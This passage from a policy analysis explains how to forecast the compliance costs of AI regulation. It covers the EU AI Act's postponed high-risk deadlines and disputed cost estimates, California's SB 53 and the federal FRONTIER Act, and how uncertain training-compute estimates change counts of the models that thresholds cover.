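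An estimate for California's previous frontier AI bill, SB 1047, would have been even less useful, because that bill would have required shutdown mechanisms and third-party audits, and SB 53 requires neither. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

### The EU's postponed deadlines

Besides its duties for general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Under the original Act, these requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses and a year later for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

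The technical standards describing how companies could comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would oversee those companies. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to link the start of the requirements to the availability of standards or other support. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for products, a delay of 12 months. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

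The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) forecast that the Commission's proposal would save about €297 million to €433 million a year. Several of the changes it costed are different in the adopted law.

| Proposed change | Forecast saving per year | What the adopted law did |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure staff understand AI | €222.75 million | Kept a weaker duty |
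| Delay high-risk requirements until standards are ready | €68–204 million | Set fixed later dates |
| Move some supervision to the EU's AI Office | €3.7 million | Gave the AI Office powers over some systems |
| Reduce paperwork for companies just above the small-business limit | €2.5 million | Extended some relief to these companies |
| End registration of systems exempt from high-risk status | €0.15 million | Kept registration, with fewer details to enter |

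The largest saving came from removing the duty to ensure "AI literacy", meaning that staff know enough about AI to use it properly. Parliament and the Council had added this duty to the Commission's proposal while negotiating the original Act, so the Act's impact assessment did not include its cost. The Commission first estimated that cost when it wanted to remove the duty.

The figure was rough. The Commission estimated that 222,750 companies with at least ten employees use AI, and multiplied that number by €1,000. In a survey of companies that had joined a voluntary AI pact, 36 percent put their extra annual cost between zero and €10,000. The Commission assumed a much lower average because large companies were overrepresented and many firms would train their staff anyway. Adjusting for the baseline is reasonable, but the survey does not show that €1,000 is the right average.

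The adopted law still requires companies to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The new duty is less strict than the old one, so some of the €222.75 million saving may remain, but not all of it. Without that item, the forecast drops to between €74 million and €210 million.

The saving from the delay depends on another survey. The original impact assessment put the cost of the high-risk requirements at €200 million to €600 million a year, including verification, if standards were available. The Commission estimated that complying without standards would cost 34 percent more, and that waiting for standards would avoid this extra cost. It did not show how it calculated the 34 percent, but the survey answers produce that figure as follows:

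**20% × 80 + 13.33% × 65 + 26.67% × 35 = 34**

A fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80 percent, and this calculation counts them as 80 percent. For those who chose ranges of 50 to 80 percent or 20 to 50 percent, it uses the midpoints. The remaining 40 percent of respondents gave no figure, and it counts them as expecting no increase. Averaging only the respondents who gave a figure would produce an increase of about 57 percent and a saving of €113 million to €340 million. Neither treatment is clearly right, but the second raises the forecast by two thirds.

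Fixed dates also make the forecast less reliable, because the standards may still be missing in December 2027. Companies would then face the extra cost that the delay was supposed to avoid. Since the delay became law only six days before the old deadline, some companies had probably already paid to prepare without standards.

Before the law passed, the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* called the Commission's savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided". The Commission prepared no impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no real policy options to compare. Its table lists savings but no new compliance costs for companies. The adopted law adds some, including the cost of complying with a ban from December 2026 on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Providers without reasonable safeguards can be liable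 if their systems foreseeably produce such images, so some will have to pay for filters and monitoring.

Delay can reduce the cost of a rule by giving companies time to find cheaper methods. Harrington and colleagues think this happened with the phase-out of CFCs, because companies worked hard on substitutes during the two years EPA spent developing its rule. But a US vehicle inspection programme introduced long after its 1992 deadline still cost substantially more than forecast. A forecaster should lower a cost estimate because of a delay only if there is a specific reason to expect cheaper compliance, such as a standard due before the new date.

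### Federal proposals in the United States

Commerce's 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on large training runs never took effect. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. The forecast of 5,000 hours a year therefore can't be checked against an outcome, and CCIA's objection to it will remain unresolved.

The forecast could still mislead someone who applies it to a different rule, most likely the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on July 23, 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, the same amount of computation as in the Commerce proposal. An updated count of companies above the threshold might therefore serve for both, but the hours per company would not, because the duties are different. Under the Act, large developers would have to publish and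 follow a safety framework and report incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess them.

Nobody can cost much of this from the bill alone, because it leaves the minimum contents of a framework and the licensing of outside assessors to later rules, which an under secretary at the Commerce Department would write. The department could also change the compute threshold. Anyone making an estimate now has to assume what those rules will contain, and will need to revise the estimate when Commerce proposes them.

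The bill's text may change too. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee session in September to amend the bill and vote on it. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, he hoped to add requirements for containing models. Depending on their wording, these could require security engineering, which would cost far more than writing a report.

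House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it, possibly with different text.

Federal legislation could also make forecasts for state laws obsolete. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered an earlier draft from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A five-year cost forecast for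 SB 53 should allow for some chance that California's duties will not apply for all five years.

### Keeping the forecast up to date

A forecaster should first record exactly which text they are costing, including the bill number and the date of the latest amendment. "SB 53" alone is not specific enough, because the versions before and after September 5 assign work to different agencies. If the law leaves details to later rules or standards, the forecaster should also record what they assume those will require.

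The estimate should list each duty separately, with the number of companies covered, the cost for each, the agency responsible and the start date, so that analysts can revise one part without redoing the rest. Under California's SB 53, the agency responsible for planning a public computing cluster estimated that the planning would cost $2.5 million but could not provide a breakdown, so nobody could tell how much to subtract if legislators dropped part of the work.

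After each amendment, the forecaster should compare the new text with this list and re-cost whatever has changed. There may not be time for a full revision. The Assembly voted on SB 53 only seven days after its last amendment, for example, but forecasters could still have told legislators that the total was incomplete because it omitted the Office of Emergency Services. Duties that lawmakers add during negotiations need particular attention because the original assessment has no figure for them.

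Finally, the forecaster should state the chance that the rule will start late, change substantially or never apply. Suppose a rule would cost companies $10 million a year and the forecast covers four years. The forecaster gives it a 50 percent chance of starting on time, a 30 percent chance of starting a year late and a 20 percent chance of never applying. If companies spend nothing before the rule starts, the expected cost is

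**0.5 × $40 million + 0.3 × $30 million + 0.2 × $0 = $29 million**

The forecast should give the $40 million as well as the $29 million, because a company deciding how much to set aside needs to know what the rule would cost if it applies on time. Publishing only $29 million would also make the forecast hard to check, because none of the three scenarios produces that figure. If companies are likely to prepare early, the second and third scenarios should include what they spend before they learn of the delay or repeal.

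These probabilities will be partly guesswork, but a forecaster can look for warning signs. For the EU's high-risk requirements, the missing standards and unappointed authorities were known by November 2025, at least eight months before the first deadline. For a bill in Congress, the signs include whether a committee has approved it, how much time remains in the term and whether its sponsors are still negotiating major provisions.

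## Counting the models and developers a compute threshold will cover

Once the text of a rule is settled, the forecaster has to count what it covers. An error in this count makes the total wrong too, and regulators have counted both too few and too many. EPA's hazardous waste forecasts were too low because they left out batteries and fluorescent lamps. OSHA's cotton dust standard affected fewer workers than the agency had forecast, which helps explain why it cost much less than expected.

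Both agencies counted things that already existed. A compute threshold mostly applies to models that nobody has trained yet, and developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train their existing models.

### Models, developers and large developers

California's SB 53 needs three separate counts. The cost of transparency reports depends on the number of new models above 10^26 operations, and the cost of incident reporting on the number of developers that have trained one. The cost of safety frameworks depends on how many of those developers also pass the $500 million revenue test. Here is an invented industry:

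| Developer | Annual revenue | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | 4 |
| B | $900 million | 2 |
| C | $200 million | 1 |

These companies must produce seven transparency reports but two safety frameworks. A forecaster who multiplied the cost of a framework by the number of models would get 3.5 times the correct total for frameworks.

The three counts can also grow at different rates. Developer A could release ten models next year without changing the number of developers. Developer C could become a large developer by selling more, without any new training. A company with billions in investment but few customers stays below the revenue threshold, however large its models are. New York's original test, based on compute spending, would have covered it.

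A forecaster also needs to count new models separately from the running total. The work of publishing a report at each release depends on how many models come out that year, while the work of keeping documentation up to date depends on how many earlier models are still on the market. That number is smaller than the total ever released because developers retire old models.

### Why a fixed threshold covers more models each year

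*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it increases tenfold in about 20 months. If today's largest model only just reaches a threshold, then in 20 months a model trained with a tenth of the computation of the largest model at that time will reach it too, and in 40 months so will a model trained with a hundredth. More companies can build these smaller models than can build the largest one.

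More companies will also cross the thresholds as chips get cheaper. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, can perform nearly 10^15 operations a second in the number format developers have usually used for training. If it achieves 40 percent of that speed and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost roughly $14 million, and 10^26 operations cost $140 million. These figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments, but a well-funded startup could probably already afford to cross the EU's threshold, while California's is probably still too expensive for most of them.

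### A forecast to the end of 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various compute thresholds. The forecast starts with all the computing power available for AI and divides it up in three steps, rather than guessing each company's plans.

The first step is to estimate the world's stock of AI computing for each year up to 2028, which depends on how many chips manufacturers produce and how fast the chips are. The estimate has to cover the whole world because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably have less than half of the computing, according to calculations by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training. Epoch expects the top labs' share to grow.

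Next, the forecaster separates compute used for training from compute used for other purposes, such as answering customers' questions and running research experiments. Outsiders have little data on this split. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released more than a year after Kumar and Manning made their forecast, includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation. One company's split is weak evidence about the industry's, but forecasters can check their assumption against it.

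The third step allocates the training computation to models of different sizes, using the pattern among past models. For each range of sizes, the calculation amounts to

**number of models = total computing × training share × share for that size ÷ average computation per model**

As an example with invented numbers, suppose all AI chips together perform 10^28 operations in a year, and developers use 30 percent of those, or 3 × 10^27, to train models.

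| Size of model | Share of training | Operations | Average model | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | 50% | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^26 | 5 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 30% | 9 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 30 |
| Below 10^25 | 20% | 6 × 10^26 | not needed | not needed |

There are 35 models above 10^25 and five above 10^26. An error in the first two steps changes both counts in proportion, so halving the training share halves them. An error in the third step can move the two counts in opposite directions. If developers moved a tenth of their training budget from the largest models to the middle group, the count above 10^26 would fall from five to four, but the count above 10^25 would rise from 35 to 44. Each smaller model uses so little of the budget that a modest error in the group's share changes the count a lot.

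Kumar and Manning estimate that by the end of 2028 there will be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26. These are 90 percent ranges, so if the method and its assumptions are right, the true number has a 5 percent chance of being below each range and a 5 percent chance of being above it. They also expect each year to add more models than the year before.

A threshold that moves with the industry gives a much steadier count. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a rule covering only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, but developers would find it harder to plan because whether the rule covered a model would depend on what their competitors had trained.

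Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, using models that were already known. Developers had not yet begun to put large amounts of computation into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. The method could therefore fit that period well and still misjudge how developers will divide their computation in 2028.

They think their counts are more likely to be too low than too high. A count based on public records misses undocumented models, and according to Epoch AI, this problem gets worse as a threshold falls further behind the largest models. More of the models just above the threshold are then unremarkable ones that don't meet Epoch's criteria for a notable model or whose developers publish little about them. A regulator would still have to deal with those models.

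Recent releases also make the bottom of the range look low. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25, and about two a month had appeared in 2024. Reaching 103 by the end of 2028 would take 73 more in three and a half years, or about 21 a year, slightly fewer than in 2024. Reaching 306 would take about 79 a year. The low end therefore requires the number of new models each year to stop growing, which nobody in this debate expects.

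Epoch projects about ten models above the higher threshold, 10^26, by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. At a steady growth rate, the count would slightly more than double each year and reach 45 to 95 models around the end of 2028, depending on whether Epoch's dates refer to the start or the end of the year. Those figures fall in the lower two thirds of Kumar and Manning's range. The agreement is reassuring but not very strong evidence, because both forecasts rely on similar public data about past models and would share its errors. Epoch gives 80 percent intervals, so its ranges should look narrower than Kumar and Manning's even where the two are equally uncertain.

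### What lawmakers expected to cover

When the EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, the European Commission said it captured the most advanced models at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. Eighteen months later, Epoch counted more than 30 models above the threshold. The Commission's description was correct in 2023, but a multi-year cost forecast based on two models would have undercounted the models covered by a factor of 15 before the duties began to apply.

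The number of models subject to the EU's extra duties can also differ from the number above the 10^25 threshold, because a provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. A forecaster should start with the compute count and then adjust for both.

Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release, describes SB 53's target in words, as the largest AI companies. Legislators then narrowed that group by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, one of the changes that a September California State Assembly committee analysis lists as meant to address opponents' concerns. The legislators knew that this left some developers out. One of the law's findings, reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53* (2025), is that models from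 smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

BIS's 2024 estimate of zero to 15 companies is the closest thing to an official count for the 10^26 threshold. In late 2026 the obvious candidates are the five developers on Epoch's list: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta. All of them belong to companies with revenue far above $500 million, so each is a large developer in California if it has trained a model above the threshold. Other technology companies and the leading Chinese labs are harder to judge. A range of five to 15 developers seems reasonable, but it is a judgement, since there is no conclusive public record of who has crossed 10^26.

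The expectation has roughly held for the largest companies, but the law doesn't cover everything they do. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called that a mistake. A forecaster who counts a developer as covered knows that it has duties, but not that a particular event will trigger one.

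Lawmakers can also change the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned before SB 53, advised them to provide ways to update both the number and the type of measurement. An early version of the bill would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law has a state department recommend changes each year and leaves the decision to the legislature. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces the state's next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight.

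### How wrong public estimates of training compute can be

Almost every count of models above a threshold relies on outsiders' guesses, because the leading developers keep their training figures secret. In a rare disclosure on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

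Outsiders estimate computation in two main ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the training time. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Chips in real training runs are much slower than that, and at 40 percent of full speed the figure is about 7.5 × 10^19.

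The other method uses the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. For a standard language model, the approximation is

**training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are pieces of text, usually a word or part of a word. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models only the active parameters count.

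A discussion that followed Kaplan's article shows how much such an estimate can change. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) raised the implications for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied by revising his estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and about 120 tokens per parameter, but now guessed 450 billion and 60.

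| | Old guess | New guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training operations | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Neither change looks extreme, but together they cut the estimate by a factor of four, from three times California's threshold to below it. Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins, so an error about how efficiently the company serves its customers led to an error in the estimate of training compute.

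He also changed his mind about the number format. Chips run faster with less precise numbers, typically about twice as fast when each number takes up half as much space. So someone who knows exactly how many chips a developer used, and for how long, can still misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two. Nesov puts the speed difference between the two usual formats at a factor of 4.4 on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips.

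People also disagree about which computation to count. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed for measuring training compute. They wanted regulators to count only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much computation, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of. The EU's AI Act also counts later training and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the main run. A model with a main run of 9 × 10^25 operations crosses California's threshold if later training adds just over 11 percent. Whether to count later training matters more now because developers use much more reinforcement learning than they did in 2024. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes later training. Kaplan's statement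 is therefore close to what California's law measures, and the low number isn't just a result of leaving out later training.

Even the number of models depends on what counts as a model. Nesov suspects that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training, not a new model built from scratch. If so, a count of main training runs would include one model, while a count of releases would include two. Counting releases is usually the better choice for a duty that applies at each release.

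### What the error does to a count

The effect depends on where most models are in relation to the threshold. Kumar and Manning's ranges for 2028 give a starting point. The middle of their range is about 178 models at 10^25 and 82 at 10^26 (taking the middle as the point the same number of times above the bottom as below the top), so a tenfold increase in the threshold reduces the count by a factor of about 2.2. If the number of models falls at that rate throughout, then

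**estimated count ÷ true count = (estimated compute ÷ true compute)^0.34**

If the estimates were three times too high, the count would be about 45 percent too high. If they were four times too high, the count would be about 60 percent too high, and the true number of models above 10^26 would be 51 instead of 82. That is a serious error, but 51 is still within the existing range of 45 to 148.

A count for 2026 is much more fragile, because 10^26 is still close to the largest models and a single correction can remove many of them at once. Suppose that the three invented developers' seven models all come from public estimates, and that every estimate is three times too high. In units of 10^26 operations:

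| Developer | Public estimates | True figures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 4, 2, 1.5 | 4, 1.3, 0.7, 0.5 |
| B | 2.5, 1.2 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| C | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The number of models above the threshold falls from seven to two, and the number of developers from three to one. Developer A must still maintain a safety framework, at the same cost, but it owes two transparency reports instead of four. Developers B and C have no duties under the law.

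Anthropic probably resembles developer A. Kaplan wrote that most of the year's models were below 10^26, so some may have been higher. Nesov thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26. If Nesov is right, Kaplan's disclosure lowers the number of covered Claude models but doesn't remove Anthropic from the count of large developers. The correction matters most for companies whose largest model appeared to be slightly over the threshold.

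A forecast like Kumar and Manning's works differently because it starts from the world's chips rather than a list of models. If individual models need less computation than the forecaster assumed, the same computing budget can train more of them. In the earlier example, developers used 1.5 × 10^27 operations to train five models averaging 3 × 10^26. If the average were 9 × 10^25, that budget would be enough to train about 17 models, all just under the 10^26 threshold. The count above 10^26 would fall from five to zero, and the count above 10^25 would rise from 35 to about 47. Developers might instead have used the computing they saved to run experiments or serve customers. In that case, the forecast would have overestimated the share of computing used for training, and the count above 10^25 would barely change.

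Kaplan's statement covers one company, so it does not justify dividing every public estimate by three. Developers that release their models for others to download often publish the number of parameters and tokens, so estimates for those models should be fairly accurate. For secretive developers, a forecaster can report two counts, one based on the public estimates and one based on reduced estimates. The errors can't be assumed to be independent and average out, because the same few estimators apply similar assumptions to all the leading labs. If they overestimate one, they may well overestimate the others.

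Regulators can get better figures by asking developers, who each know roughly how much compute they used. Heim and Koessler point out that the companies renting out the chips could confirm a developer's figure without learning trade secrets. The Commission's guidelines for the AI Act let providers estimate their training compute within a margin of 30 percent, which is far more accurate than outside guesses and would leave only models quite close to the threshold in doubt.

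### The dispute over 10^25

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months. That would be well above the 2024 pace and hard to reconcile with the low end of Kumar and Manning's forecast. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

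The same number became controversial in Washington that autumn, when a draft federal safety bill with a cutoff of 10^25 operations began circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attributed the draft to Anthropic and warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported in October. On November 30 he added that smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb than their richer competitors would. He compared the cutoff with leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times as high, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

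Sacks is right that a fixed cutoff at 10^25 will cover more and more companies, and at $14 million per training run, some will be startups. His claim about "most of Silicon Valley" is much harder to support. The top of Kumar and Manning's range is 306 models worldwide by the end of 2028, and many developers will have several each. The number of companies could be far larger only if the bill also counted a business that fine-tunes someone else's model as the developer of a new one. Under the EU's guidelines, a business that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training computation. Whether the federal bill has a similar rule could matter more to startups than the choice between 10^25 and 10^26.

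His figure of 10^27 also probably doesn't apply to all leading models. Kaplan published his article four days later, and if some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 operations, they were less than ten times above the proposed cutoff, and raising it to 10^26 would exempt them. This is the best argument for a low threshold, and it comes from a company with a stake in the bill.

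Heim and Koessler give reasons to move a threshold in either direction. The reason to lower it is that more efficient training lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. Raising it makes sense if models just above the line prove fairly safe, or if the duties begin to fall on companies with few resources. Heim and Koessler see a threshold as a first filter that identifies models for closer examination, and think it generally shouldn't be used alone to determine which safety measures a developer must take. On that view, a low threshold is easier to defend when crossing it only means notifying a regulator than when it brings expensive testing for every model.

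In Kumar and Manning's forecast, raising the cutoff tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26, removes only slightly more than half of the models covered by the end of 2028. A revenue test like California's would do more for the startups Sacks is worried about, and it would still cover a large developer's model at 8 × 10^25. But a small company with a dangerous model would be exempt from the duties that depend on revenue, however much computation it had used.

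## Estimating the cost of documentation and conformity checks under the EU AI Act

A cost forecast needs a unit cost as well as a count of what the rule covers. The best-documented dispute about unit cost concerns the EU's AI Act. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, forecast that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025. The European Commission forecast €100 million to €500 million for 2025, plus about €100 million for verification. Both took their unit costs from the same study.

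These forecasts cover the Act's high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models subject to compute thresholds. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must document how it works and complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, most providers would do this check themselves, but some systems would need an outside body to do it.

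### The cost of one system

The Commission hired CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to do the study. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) divided the planned rules into five requirements. They used standard German government tables to estimate how many minutes each task would take, and added the cost of outside services and extra staff.

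| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The tasks take 343 hours, at €32 an hour. The rest of the money buys data (€500), security testing (€5,000) and a fifth of an employee's time (€12,800):

**343 × €32 + €500 + €5,000 + €12,800 ≈ €29,277**

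The researchers assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, so by their estimate compliance adds 17.22 percent to that cost. They left out the cost of reaching the market later, and they also left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants because these vary too much between companies.

Most experts at one of the study's workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for AI staff. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, made the same objection. All but €5,500 of the total is labour, so doubling wages would raise the cost per system to about €53,000, or 31 percent of the development cost.

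The European Commission used only some of these figures in its impact assessment. It left out robustness and accuracy, because a company following normal practice would test its product anyway, and human oversight, which it treated as a cost to the customer using the system. That left €10,780, which the Commission rounded to about €10,000 and then reduced by a third for other work that companies would do without the law, giving €6,000 to €7,000 per system. The Commission called this 4 to 5 percent of €170,000, though the correct range is 3.5 to 4.1 percent.

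So there were two official unit costs in 2021, one more than four times the other. Haataja and Bryson warned readers in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021) to treat the study and the impact assessment as separate sources, and thought the Center for Data Innovation had missed the difference.

### How one study produced €31 billion and €2.4 billion

The Center's total for five years was €31 billion, according to Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The figure is easy to reproduce. Renda and colleagues had projected AI investment in the EU from two market forecasts, and the higher projection adds up to €182 billion for 2021 to 2025. Multiplying that by the compliance percentage gives

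**€182.0 billion × 17.22% = €31.3 billion**

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) concluded that the Center had probably done this. However, the same method gives €11.4 billion for 2025 alone, slightly more than the Center's €10.9 billion.

CEPS objected that the Center applied the 17 percent to all AI investment, although the Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which CEPS researchers had assumed were 10 percent of the total. CEPS also objected that the Center ignored the study's deduction for what companies already do, known as the business-as-usual factor, which starts at about 9 percent a year and reaches 36 percent in 2025.

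| Step, 2021–2025 | Center | CEPS |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in the EU | €182.0 billion | €182.0 billion |
| Compliance at 17.22% | €31.3 billion | €31.3 billion |
| After the business-as-usual deduction | no deduction | €24.2 billion |
| Share of systems covered | 100% | 10% |
| Total | €31.3 billion | €2.4 billion |

The covered share accounts for a factor of ten and the deduction for a factor of only 1.3. CEPS was right on both points, and the €31 billion doesn't follow even from the Center's own view of the law. The Center estimated that high-risk sectors made up about 35 percent of the economy by value, and using that figure instead of 100 percent would have given €11 billion. CEPS considered 35 percent far too high as well, because the Act lists particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not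 every use of AI in a school.

The Commission's calculation for 2025 started from almost the same investment figure:

| 2025 | Center's method | CEPS | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment in the EU | €66.3 billion | €66.3 billion | €65 billion |
| Compliance cost, share of investment | 17.22% | 10.96% | 4–5% |
| Share of systems covered | 100% | 10% | 5–15% |
| Compliance cost | €11.4 billion | €726 million | €130–488 million |

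The Commission rounded its result to €100 million to €500 million.

None of these totals includes conformity assessment. Renda and colleagues added its cost, assuming that an outside body would examine every high-risk system. They expected the assessment to cost €16,800 for 70 percent of systems, because those products already undergo a similar examination, and €23,000 for the other 30 percent. At an average of €18,660, assessing about 39,000 high-risk systems would cost €727 million, which doubles their total for 2025. The Commission estimated only about €100 million. It expected outside reviews to cost €3,000 to €7,500 and most providers to check their own systems.

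It is also unclear whether the calculation treats the cost as recurring. Renda and colleagues call the €29,277 an annual cost, but for each year they multiply it only by the number of systems developed that year. If companies had to pay it every year for each system still in use, the 2025 bill would also cover systems from 2021 to 2024 and be about 2.7 times as high. The Commission treated its estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 as a one-off cost.

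The investment figure is another weak point. *AI Watch*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, projected €22.4 billion for 2025, a third of the study's higher projection. A later *AI Watch* report estimated that the EU had invested €12.7 billion to €16 billion in 2020, more than the €10.7 billion in the study's higher projection. According to the OECD, the EU had largely met a target of €20 billion a year by 2023, compared with €32 billion in the study's higher projection for that year. The definitions differ, but investment seems to have started higher and grown more slowly than the study assumed. With investment of €22.4 billion and CEPS's other assumptions, compliance in 2025 would have cost about €245 million.

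None of these costs arose on schedule. Renda and colleagues assumed the law would take effect in 2022, but the high-risk duties now start in December 2027 at the earliest. Up to 2025, companies had spent money only on preparing for them.

### Who already has a quality management system

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system (QMS), a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. Renda and colleagues estimated that setting up a QMS, having it audited and getting one product approved would cost €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. Most of these numbers came from one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who described a medical device company with 100 employees. Six of the 11 respondents to a workshop survey considered them the most realistic estimates.

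Mueller's release puts compliance costs at up to €400,000 for a small or mid-sized company, apparently the sum of €330,050 and €71,400. In *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, a 2021 WIRED article excerpted on ITIF's site, he says his figure includes the cost of a quality management system (QMS). The €400,000 does include it, but the €31 billion probably doesn't, because the 17.22 percent figure reproduces that total without any QMS cost. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had a QMS, and that including it would be "misleading".

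The impact assessment supports that claim for only two groups of companies. Those whose products already need outside approval have a quality management system (QMS), and the Commission presumed that sellers of remote biometric identification for public places do too, because customers would not risk buying an unchecked system. A startup selling recruitment software is in neither group but needs a QMS under the Act. The Commission did not say how many companies already have one, and Renda and colleagues expected smaller companies to be less likely to.

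Having a QMS doesn't remove the cost either. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 100 employees would still pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and get one product approved, mostly for audits and information security. For smaller companies, they divided the costs into a fixed part and a part that depends on size:

**total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × employees ÷ 100**

The published first-year results are for a company with 50 employees. Applying the same formula to a company with ten shows how much of the cost is fixed.

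| Employees | Without a QMS | With a QMS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €136,000–167,000 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €159,000–202,000 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €189,000–246,000 |

A company with ten employees and no QMS would pay more than 60 percent as much as one with 100 employees, partly because the formula includes a full-time compliance employee at €62,400 a year for every company. A tiny company might avoid that expense by sharing or outsourcing the work. The researchers wrote that this salary is indistinguishable from normal practice for companies with an existing QMS, but they counted it in those companies' costs anyway. Without it, a 50-person company with a QMS would pay about €97,000 to €140,000.

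The Commission's assessment of the effect on small businesses compared its estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 with the €174,000 of value that an average small or medium-sized company adds in a year. The comparison looks reassuring only because it omits the cost of a QMS. A ten-person company without one would face a first-year cost of more than €174,000, though few AI startups are average companies.

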